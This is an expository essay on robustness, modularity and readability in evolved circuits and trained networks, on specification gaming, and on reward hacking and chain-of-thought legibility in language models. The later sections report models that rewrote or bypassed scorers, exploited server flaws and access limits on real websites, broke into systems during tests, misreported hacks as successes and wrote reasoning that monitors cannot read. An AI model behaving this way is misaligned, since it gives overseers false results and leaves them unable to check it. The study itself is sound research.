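Robot controllers evolved in simulation face a similar problem, since a simulator contains regularities that the real world lacks. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied it in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995). They simulated a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using measurements from a real one, and evolved recurrent networks to avoid obstacles or seek light. They ran the search with no noise in the simulator, with the amount they had observed on the robot, and with twice that amount. Then they loaded the networks onto the real robot and compared its behaviour with the simulation.

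The match was best when the amount of noise was realistic. With no noise, a network can rely on sensor readings more exact than a real sensor could give. With too much, it can rely on the noise itself, for instance to shake the robot out of a corner. Adding more noise therefore does not always select more strongly for robustness.

Jakobi took the idea further in a 1997 paper on what he called the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. He modelled only the few features of the world that the behaviour needed, and varied everything else at random from trial to trial. In one task, a lamp shone from one side of the corridor of a T-maze, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the junction. A controller that used an accidental feature of the simulator would do well in one trial and badly in the next, so only controllers that relied on the chosen features could score consistently well. The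 evolved controllers also worked on a real Khepera robot.

If the method has worked, an analyst can find the causes of the robot's behaviour on a short list that the experimenter wrote, and can rule out incidental influences such as a soldering iron in the laboratory. But the list covers only what the controller responds to. The network between sensors and motors can be as tangled as before, and Jakobi measured success by the robot's behaviour.

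Miller and Hartmann put the noise inside the components, and their experiment shows most clearly how its form matters. They simulated circuits made of "messy" multiplexers. If a and b are the two inputs and c is the control signal that selects one of them, a messy multiplexer has the output

$$y = a(1-c) + bc + mr$$

where r is a random number between −1 and 1 and m sets the amount of noise. With m = 0 and signals of exactly 0 or 1, it is an ordinary digital part. The task was to multiply two two-bit numbers, which gives 64 output bits over all sixteen possible inputs. The score was the number of correct bits after rounding.

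In the first version, each candidate had to work with fifteen different sets of random numbers. Miller and Hartmann evolved about 500 circuits at six levels of noise. Without noise, a run took 2,000 generations on average, and with noise at m = 0.25 it took more than 30,000. The circuits that had evolved with more noise worked better when the noise was increased further. They also tended to have fewer gates, although size did not affect the score.

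The equation suggests that this is because errors can add up from gate to gate, which makes shorter chains safer. If the control signals are exact, an error on the selected input passes through a gate undiminished, and the gate adds up to m of its own. After k gates in a row the error can reach km, and rounding gives the wrong bit once it exceeds 0.5. That takes more than ten gates with m = 0.05, but only three with m = 0.25.

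In another version, they drew the random numbers only once, at the start of a run, so each gate had its own fixed error. They also gave fully correct circuits a bonus for unused gates. The smallest purely digital solution appears to need seven gates, but as the noise level rose, more of the evolved circuits had six. One of these, evolved with m = 0.4, had gate errors ranging from −0.39 to 0.40 and used them to do what would otherwise need another gate.

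A logic diagram of the six-gate circuit would look simpler than one of the digital circuit, but it would not explain the correct answers without the error of each gate. When the noise changed between tests, the search had to find circuits that didn't depend on it, but when the same kind of noise stayed fixed, the search found circuits that used it like another component. Because the circuit's world is simulated, though, anyone can inspect all of its "physics" and verify the circuit mathematically, as Miller and Hartmann point out.

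### A score for modularity

Other experimenters were after structure. They needed a number for how modular a network is, and most use Q, a score that the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced. Divide the network into groups. For each group s, let l_s be the number of connections inside it and d_s the total number of connection ends attached to its members. With L connections in the whole network,

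$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected if the connection ends were joined at random. A program searches for the division with the highest Q.

Two triangles joined by a single line have seven connections, three inside each triangle and one between them. Each triangle has seven of the 14 connection ends. Treating each triangle as a group gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36, while treating the whole network as one group gives 0.

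A program searching through many possible divisions will find one with a high Q even in a random network, especially one with few connections. Comparisons between networks of different density can therefore mislead unless the experimenter corrects for this effect. Q also measures only the wiring, so a group of neurons can have a high score without doing any job that a person could name.

### Goals that change in parts

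Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), asked why living things are modular when evolved networks usually aren't. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal had four inputs and could be written as

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{AND}\ (z \text{ XOR } w)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A circuit could compute this with one part for each XOR and a third part to combine them. When the goal stayed fixed, the search usually found correct circuits that did not divide up in this way.

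Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between G₁ and a second goal, which used the same two XORs but had OR in place of AND. The populations evolved modular circuits with recognisable XOR parts and adapted quickly to each switch. A circuit with separate parts could adapt by changing a few connections at the end, while a tangled circuit was likely to need changes throughout.

The researchers found the same in small neural networks that took input from a "retina" of eight pixels and had to combine classifications of its left and right halves. To compare networks of different sizes, they rescaled Q by where each network fell between random networks and the most modular ones possible with the same number of parts.

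Switching between goals produced modules only when the goals shared subgoals. When the switching stopped, modular populations drifted back towards tangled designs. If the goal never changes, a modular circuit has no advantage over a tangled one that scores as well.

Kashtan and Alon's experiment is the best example in the evolutionary literature of structure that a person can read. An engineer can point to a part and call it an XOR, because Kashtan and Alon wrote the subgoals themselves and built them into the sequence of goals. In Nolfi's robot, the modules did not match an observer's division of the task. When nobody knows a task's parts in advance, it isn't obvious how to choose a sequence of goals that would separate them.

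Whether modules evolve also depends on how the search encodes its candidates. HyperNEAT evolves a small pattern generator rather than a list of connections. The generator takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight between them, which makes regular, repetitive wiring easy to produce. *Investigating Whether HyperNEAT Produces Modular Neural Networks* (2010), by Jeff Clune, Benjamin Beckmann and colleagues, reported that HyperNEAT did not produce modular networks on the retina problem, even though performance improved when the experimenters imposed modules by hand.

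In 2011, Phillip Verbancsics and Kenneth Stanley evolved modular solutions to the retina problem with a modified version of HyperNEAT. They used one output to set whether a connection existed and another to set its weight, and they started the search with a preference for short connections. Clune later tested a similar pressure by itself.

### A price on connections

Brains pay for their wiring in material, energy and delay. Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson, in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), tested whether such a price is enough to produce modules when the goal never changes. Their networks had to say whether there were target patterns on both the left and the right side of the eight-pixel retina. In one condition only performance counted. In the other, selection also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections:

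$$C = \sum_{(i,j)} d_{ij}^{\,2}$$

where d_ij is the distance between two connected neurons. The search kept the two aims separate instead of subtracting one from the other, and it took the cost into account only a quarter of the time, so performance remained the more important aim. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

| Selection for | Median Q | Runs whose best network separated left from right |
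|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.18 | none |
| Performance and low connection cost | 0.42 | 56% |

The penalty did not reduce performance on this small task, and the penalized networks adapted faster to new goals. The experiment did not reward modularity and, unlike Kashtan and Alon's, did not use a sequence of goals to indicate the subgoals.

The right-hand column is better evidence of modularity than Q. Penalizing connections leaves fewer of them, and sparse networks tend to have a high Q anyway. The right-hand column counts how often the modules separated the inputs from the two sides, which is unlikely to happen so often by chance. But the penalty did not produce this separation reliably. In 44 per cent of the runs, the most modular division of the network did not match the obvious division of the task.

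Joost Huizinga, Mouret and Clune later added the same cost to HyperNEAT and obtained networks that were both modular and regular. So when HyperNEAT failed in 2010, its encoding had made modules hard to find but had not ruled them out.

### Short connections in networks trained by gradient

A preference for short connections can also shape networks trained without evolution. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes all the weights a little at each step to reduce the error. In 1992, Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan tried the preference in such networks and found that it encouraged different regions to take on different parts of a task.

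Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark revived this in 2023 with the aim of making networks readable. Their paper, *Seeing is Believing*, gives each neuron a position in space and adds a charge for long connections. In outline, the training minimises

$$E + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where E is the error, w_ij the weight of a connection, d_ij its length and λ the price. At every step the charge pulls a weight towards zero with a force of λd_ij, however small the weight already is. A weight can therefore stay away from zero only if the error pushes back equally hard:

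$$\left|\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}}\right| = \lambda\, d_{ij}$$

A connection twice as long has to be twice as useful in this sense. Gradient descent can weaken a connection but can't move a neuron, so Liu and colleagues also let neurons in the same layer swap places, taking their connections with them. A swap leaves the network's outputs unchanged and can make the wiring much shorter.

On simple mathematical formulas, the trained networks separated into parts that followed the structure of the formula, and a reader could see in a drawing which inputs belonged together. But the networks were small and the researchers already knew the formulas, so the same caution applies as for Kashtan and Alon's XORs.

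Daniel Filan and colleagues measured larger networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Even without added pressure, a trained network usually divided into groups of neurons more cleanly than an untrained one, and often more cleanly than a network whose weights had been shuffled. Adding a reward for clean division increased it further, with little loss of accuracy in the simpler type of network they tried. They hoped that engineers would be able to interpret the groups. A clean division gives an analyst smaller pieces to study, but it doesn't ensure that the pieces can be interpreted.

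### Robust, modular and readable

Robustness, modularity and readability are separate properties, and an evolved design can have some without the others. Thompson and Layzell's clocked circuit was robust but unlike anything a designer would draw. The simulated oscillator of 68 gates had no modules, yet the people who studied it understood its principle. Some of Koza's analogue circuits were readable, but Gordon and Bentley report that many were impractical to build because they relied on extremely high currents that the simulator allowed. They also report that Koza's group had tested the circuits only at 27 °C.

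The three can still support one another. Rewarding robustness rules out some hidden causes, so an analyst has less to check. Penalizing connections leaves fewer paths to follow. In both cases, the designs become easier to understand only as a by-product, and only while the readable designs also score best. That can change quickly, as it did with the six-gate multiplier, where a bonus for small circuits led the search straight to designs that relied on the errors of individual gates.

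### Language models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues directly tried to make models readable. To test whether removing most of the weights made their small Python models' mechanisms easier to follow, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They removed elements by fixing each one at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the particular text, and kept only those needed to reach a set accuracy. Thompson did something similar when he clamped the cells of his circuit. The remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

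The circuit for quotation marks has 12 elements and 9 connections, and it follows much the same two-stage procedure a programmer might have written. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then writes the matching mark.

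A second example shows how such an explanation can be tested. In a task about nested lists, the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the depth by detecting opening brackets and averaging these detections over the preceding text. Because the average shrinks as more text is added, they predicted that a long list would make the model underestimate the depth and close too few brackets, and it did. The explanation let the researchers predict a failure they had not yet seen, whereas knowing the principle of Thompson's oscillator did not help with repairs.

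Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but they had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading language models have many thousands of times more.

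Their main measure was also circuit size, which has the same limits as node count does for programs. They explained only a few circuits in detail by hand, all for tasks chosen to be simple. They also report early work on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the sparse model's circuits might help explain a model already in use.

The sparse models learned only to predict text that people had written, and tracking things people have names for, such as quotation marks and brackets, helps with that. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would instead reward models for the results they achieve. Even if developers kept the limit on connections during that training, the few remaining connections could come to carry signals that are harder to name.

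## Collected reports of exploited loopholes

Some of Layzell's oscillators turned out to be radios, which scored well without doing the job he had set. Researchers in artificial evolution have many stories like this, but for years they mostly passed them on by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes about the work of more than fifty researchers. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. A journal published the collection in 2020.

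The anecdotes fall into four groups. In the first, the score measured something other than what the experimenter wanted. In the second, the search exploited a bug in a simulator or a piece of hardware. The third contains legitimate solutions that the experimenter had not expected or had thought impossible. The fourth contains results that resemble living things. For example, parasites appeared in Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs and ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own.

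### Five exploits and how they worked

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from jointed blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved them. Some of his swimmers shot through the water at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats velocity and force as constant during each step. This works well for ordinary movements, but the errors can build up in fast ones. A weight on a spring shows how. If x is its position, v its velocity, h the length of a step, and ω a number that sets how fast the weight swings, each step computes

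$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy E of the weight is proportional to v² + ω²x², and putting in the new values gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

An ideal spring would keep the same energy, but this simulated one gains some at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that takes about six seconds to swing back and forth gains 1 per cent in energy over a second. A weight that swings about three times a second gains 4 per cent at each step, so after one second it has about fifty times its initial energy. A body in water is more complicated, but the twitching swimmers gained energy from the same kind of error. Once Sims had corrected the simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

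Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs adapt to a high mutation rate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. The test had selected for this behavior, because it deleted every faster mutant except those that were slow during the test.

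Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed these tasks only part of the time, at random. A program that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent and remove any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

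GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software, and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. When researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Another experiment scored programs by comparing their output with target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and without them the scoring code gave every candidate full marks.

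Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. The simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and any force too large to store rolled over to zero. A controller could therefore apply an enormous force and get credit for putting no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

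Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what it had done last. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

### Loopholes and opaque mechanisms

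All five exploits were easy to explain once someone had noticed them. Thompson's tone discriminator, which people often describe alongside such cases, did what he wanted, but it was hard to find out how. The circuit was opaque because people didn't know its mechanism, but it didn't exploit a loophole, which is a gap between the score and the experimenter's intention.

Lehman and colleagues include other valid designs that were puzzling at first. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a multiplexer with fewer rules than seemed necessary. The experimenters suspected a scoring error and tested every possible input, and the multiplexer was right each time. They then read the code closely and found that it relied on the order in which the system evaluated the rules, so part of the logic lay outside the rules. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many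 spun their way there. Analysis showed that a huge range of genotypes produces spinning, while the textbook solution requires a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high speeds and across differences between the robots.

An optimizer can also exploit a loophole that nobody understands. Researchers at the University of Freiburg trained a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert using evolution strategies, which perturb a network's weights at random and move them towards the perturbations that scored well. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level, but the game did not advance to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, far above the previous record of around 24,000. The malfunction was obvious to anyone watching, but the researchers did not know what in the game caused it.

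| Case | Did it do what the experimenter wanted? | Could people explain it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | no | yes |
| Programs that stopped copying in the test | no | yes |
| Sorting program that returned an empty list | no | yes |
| Aircraft brake | no | yes |
| Networks that alternated between eating and not eating | no | yes |
| Multiplexer with too few rules | yes | yes |
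| Spinning robots | yes | yes |
| Thompson's tone discriminator | yes | mostly |
| Q\*bert player on the endless first level | no | not why the game let it happen |

Legibility pressure doesn't eliminate loopholes. A program that returns an empty list is about as short and readable as a program can be, so a penalty for size would have favoured it. Correcting a score doesn't make a mechanism readable, either. But a readable mechanism makes a loophole easier to find. Ellefsen and his colleagues became suspicious of their networks partly because the networks contained so little.

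### Reward hacking by language models

Reports of language models gaming their tests became more common in 2025. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, gave models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that interfered with the timing and looked up the answer the scoring system had already computed. On other tasks, it altered the comparison used to check its answer or replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. These exploits resemble the deletion of target files in GenProg, and they are also simple to explain once someone has read the code.

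In METR's tests, o3 received no reward for its score, unlike in evolutionary cases such as GenProg, where the score decided which programs survived. METR takes the hacking as a sign that the model learned during training to seek high scores this way, and then did the same on similar tasks. This explanation is plausible, but testing a finished model cannot show it directly.

Models have also bypassed limits outside scored tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used an outside web service to get past limits on their own page-fetching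 tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide, and that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Getting past a restriction to finish a task is close to reward hacking, since the model reaches the goal by a route someone meant to close. The message to the police is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether any score rewarded it. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

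### Striking cases and uneventful runs

The anecdotes in Lehman and colleagues can't show how often evolution exploits loopholes. The call asked for surprising results, the editors picked the best third of the submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Thirty-two stories selected this way fall well short of supporting Lehman and colleagues' suggestion that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. Ordinary publications have the opposite bias. Most exploits never reach a journal because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. The collection is still good evidence that many different kinds of loophole exist and that experienced people fail to foresee them.

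An incident rate is useful only if it counts the runs in which an incident could have happened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company found three break-ins in more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, or one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search found four, or one in 120 million. The rates differ so much because the second search covered far more transcripts, not because of anything about the models. A break-in was possible only where a misconfiguration had left a test connected to the internet, so the number of runs with such a connection would be a better denominator. One of the four incidents also spanned four separate runs, so the number of incidents is not the number of runs with a break-in.

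Selection also affects what outside evaluators report. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four AI companies gave METR access to their internal models, and each could have withdrawn silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

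### Measured rates

Evaluators have begun to count how often models exploit loopholes in a fixed set of tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of the figures. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how often a coding agent improves the score it is optimising without improving real performance. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Some sessions came from a public collection and others from Zhang's employer, Transluce. A language model judged each session against a written rubric.

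| Model and setting | What counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST, a set of software tasks | reward hacking | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode | attempted reward hacking | about 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | finding a known solution instead of working one out | 63% of successes | Rogero |
| Several models on Kernel-Bench | higher score without real improvement | 73.8% of evaluations | *SpecBench* |
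| Several models on ALE-Bench | the same | 46.8% of evaluations | *SpecBench* |
| Coding agents, public sessions | severe weakening of monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% of sessions | Zhang |
| Coding agents, Transluce's own sessions | the same | 0.0% of sessions | Zhang |

The reported rates of reward hacking run from zero to about 80 per cent, depending on the task, the opportunities it offers and what the evaluator counts. One model, o3, hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, although the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

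Measured rates are most useful for comparing conditions, which an anecdote cannot do. On one task, METR tried several prompts, with twenty runs for each. o3 planned a hack in 16 runs with the original prompt, in 16 when the prompt also told it not to cheat, and in 19 when the prompt told it to use only methods the designer probably intended. Differences this small could be due to chance, but neither instruction came close to stopping the behaviour.

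A short test can also miss a loophole that a longer one would reveal. In *SpecBench*, the gap between the score and real performance widened as agents took more steps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games while keeping a memory of earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover an exploit, but once a model had used one, it almost always used it again. Similarly, in the GenProg case involving target files, nothing happened for several generations, and then perfect scores appeared everywhere.

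The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites a report by the company Cursor in which they generally did, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception, and a benchmark in which Anthropic's models were the exception. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that more capable models hacked less among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems.

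All these figures depend on someone or something noticing the hacks. METR compared two methods on a set of runs by an older model. Between them they found five real hacks. Checking unusually high scores caught three, and a language model that read the transcripts caught four. Some cases are also hard to label, as when o3 wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using two graders. During training, the reward depends on a leaky grader that a model can fool, while a strict grader only audits the results. For n submissions s_j with test cases C_j, the pass rates are

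$$\rho_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j E_{\text{leaky}}(s_j, C_j), \qquad \rho_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j E_{\text{strict}}(s_j, C_j)$$

where E is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If every submission that passes the strict grader also passes the leaky one, ρ_L − ρ_S is the share that passed only because of the leak. Ofria could have used the same kind of check, by comparing copying rates in his test with those outside it.

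Ofria's programs looked harmless in the test and were not, and a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's own tools suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of how the behaviour changed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Unlike Ofria's programs, all six of their models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description pushed the results the opposite way from a true one.

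Anthropic saw a related pattern when it rebuilt one of the break-in scenarios as a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions less often than the original model, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because the surroundings were in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for a real system.

### Models that describe their own exploits

No evolved circuit could report that it was exploiting a flaw, but a language model often can. After o3 had produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. GenProg held no description of what its users wanted apart from the tests, so the question would have had no meaning for it. (Searches that rewrite a model's instructions instead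 of its weights can even leave the exploit spelled out in plain words.)

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 404 of these runs (59 per cent), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, but in 291 of those it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. A user who read one of these reports would have learned what the agent did, but would still have had to work out that the result was worthless.

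Rogero recounts that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that this reward happened to score text higher if it mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models then mentioned them more and more. A model can learn to do this without any plan to exploit the reward, in which case it has nothing to disclose. Loopholes in evolutionary searches are much the same in that respect.

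## How readable language models stay under reinforcement learning

A model's account of its own exploit helps only if someone can read it. Much of the discussion of whether such accounts will stay readable goes back to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025. The model is old, but DeepSeek published its full reward function, so outsiders know exactly what the training did and did not reward.

### English and Chinese in one answer

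DeepSeek left the content of R1-Zero's reasoning out of the reward because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Some of what emerged is easy to read. During training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and partway through one algebra problem the model wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports poor readability and chains of thought that mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretraining data, in which English and Chinese were the most common of many languages.

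DeepSeek reintroduced human input when it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the initial training examples included some of R1-Zero's reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then added the language-consistency reward, which measures the share of words in the intended language.

If a question is in English and the chain of thought has 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones, the language reward is 0.9, compared with 1 for a purely English chain. A correct answer adds a full point. The influence of the 0.1 difference depends on the other answers in the group, because DeepSeek divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If all sixteen answers are correct, and eight are purely English while the other eight have a language reward of 0.9, the points for correctness cancel out. The mean language reward is 0.95 and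 the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training on that question depends entirely on language. If only four of the sixteen are correct, the same 0.1 difference shifts an answer's advantage by only about 0.2, so the language reward has the most influence on questions the model can already solve.

DeepSeek tested how this reward affects performance by training a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. The version trained with it did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at coding. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a clearer trade-off in a small model meant to reason in the language of the question. Removing that model's language reward raised its accuracy, but it then answered every question in English.

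*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found the same drift under DeepSeek's training method. The reasoning reverted to whichever language had dominated pretraining, and performance in languages with little training text fell badly. When the dominant language is English, someone who reads only English would find the model easier to follow after reinforcement learning than before. So the drift is not away from human language as such. The reward pushes the model toward whatever works best, which depends on its pretraining text.

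The language-consistency reward also shares a weakness with node counts for evolved programs, because it measures only one easily counted property. A string of unconnected English words would earn the full reward.

DeepSeek's later training stage put further pressure on the reasoning, because DeepSeek applied the harmlessness reward to the whole response, including the reasoning. It limited this pressure by applying the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, so as to interfere less with the reasoning.

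### Fourteen models compared

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) used a language model to grade how easy the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models were to follow. Many of the models trained on outcomes wrote passages that neither people nor monitoring models could understand, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. The reasoning also became less readable as the questions got harder.

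The Claude models were the exception, and it is hard to say why, because Anthropic does not publish its rewards the way DeepSeek did. Even companies do not always know what behavior their training rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs at OpenAI in which the models that assigned rewards could accidentally see the chain of thought. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Opus 4.6. Those models came after Jose's study, so the mistake can't explain its result. But a grader that sees the reasoning may well give higher marks to reasoning it can follow, which would create accidental legibility pressure. A readable chain of thought from a commercial model is therefore weak evidence about what a reward for outcomes alone produces.

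Jose then tested whether the unreadable passages affected the model's answers. When a model had to answer from only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. The test resembles Thompson's clamping of cells in his circuit to see which ones mattered. The obvious interpretation is that the unreadable text carries part of the computation.

One problem with that reading is that cutting passages leaves gaps in the argument, and a model may do badly with gaps of any kind. Removing equal amounts of readable text would be a fairer comparison. Jose's other test points the opposite way. Sampling many answers to the same question, which holds the difficulty fixed, showed no correlation between how readable the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. It may be that a model relies on strange text it has already written but would have done equally well with plainer text.

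Some unreadable passages may come from sampling settings rather than from anything the model learned. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, because higher values produced incoherent text.

Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) treats it as a relation between a stronger model and a weaker one, because developers increasingly use chains of thought to let one model monitor another or to train smaller models. A weaker model can follow a passage that baffles a person, or the reverse.

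### "Disclaim disclaim"

OpenAI's models developed their own vocabulary. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3's reasoning. Readers of published transcripts found some of the other words o3 often uses, such as "marinade" and "overshadow", in GPT-5 as well, but not in the reasoning of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models.

o3's use of the words was partly systematic. People who went through many transcripts found that it often used a word where it roughly fitted the context, with several meanings, none quite the dictionary one. How often the words appeared also depended on the kind of task.

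OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex cites a count by the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. That is still only about one token in 180, and a reader could follow most such text without trouble. The trend is also uneven, since some readers thought GPT-5.1 wrote more ordinary reasoning than earlier models.

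### Does the strange text do anything?

A simplified version of the training step helps to separate the possible explanations. Suppose that at some point in its reasoning a model writes an odd phrase with probability p. Let q₁ be the chance of a correct answer if it writes the phrase, and q₀ the chance if it doesn't. A number θ inside the network sets the probability, with p = σ(θ), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the robot controllers. The expected reward is p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀, and policy gradient moves θ, on average, in proportion to its slope:

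$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

If the phrase helps, q₁ is larger than q₀ and the phrase spreads. Jose's deletion test is the best evidence for this explanation, in which the phrase does useful computation. The repetitions are evidence against it. The commenter who quoted o3 asks why an efficient private language would contain the same word several times in a row, and compares the process to language drift, in which wording changes because nothing rewards keeping it the same.

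If the phrase does nothing, q₁ equals q₀ and the average change is zero. Training reinforces useless words in correct answers and discourages them in wrong ones, and over many answers the two effects cancel. But each step contains only a few answers to each question, so the effects don't cancel exactly and the phrase's probability wanders at random. A strong KL penalty would pull it back, but DeepSeek's was weak, and its reference model drifted along with the text. Random wandering would take each company's models to a different vocabulary, which fits what readers found. This doesn't prove that the vocabularies arose at random, since two training runs could also settle on different useful codes.

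Other parts of training can also change the text. People who compared examples of o3's reasoning from before and after its safety training thought that the safety training had caused much of the repetition. Unlike reinforcement learning on results, safety training worked directly on the text of the reasoning. If those readers are right, the worst of o3's prose came from pressure on that text rather than from a lack of pressure.

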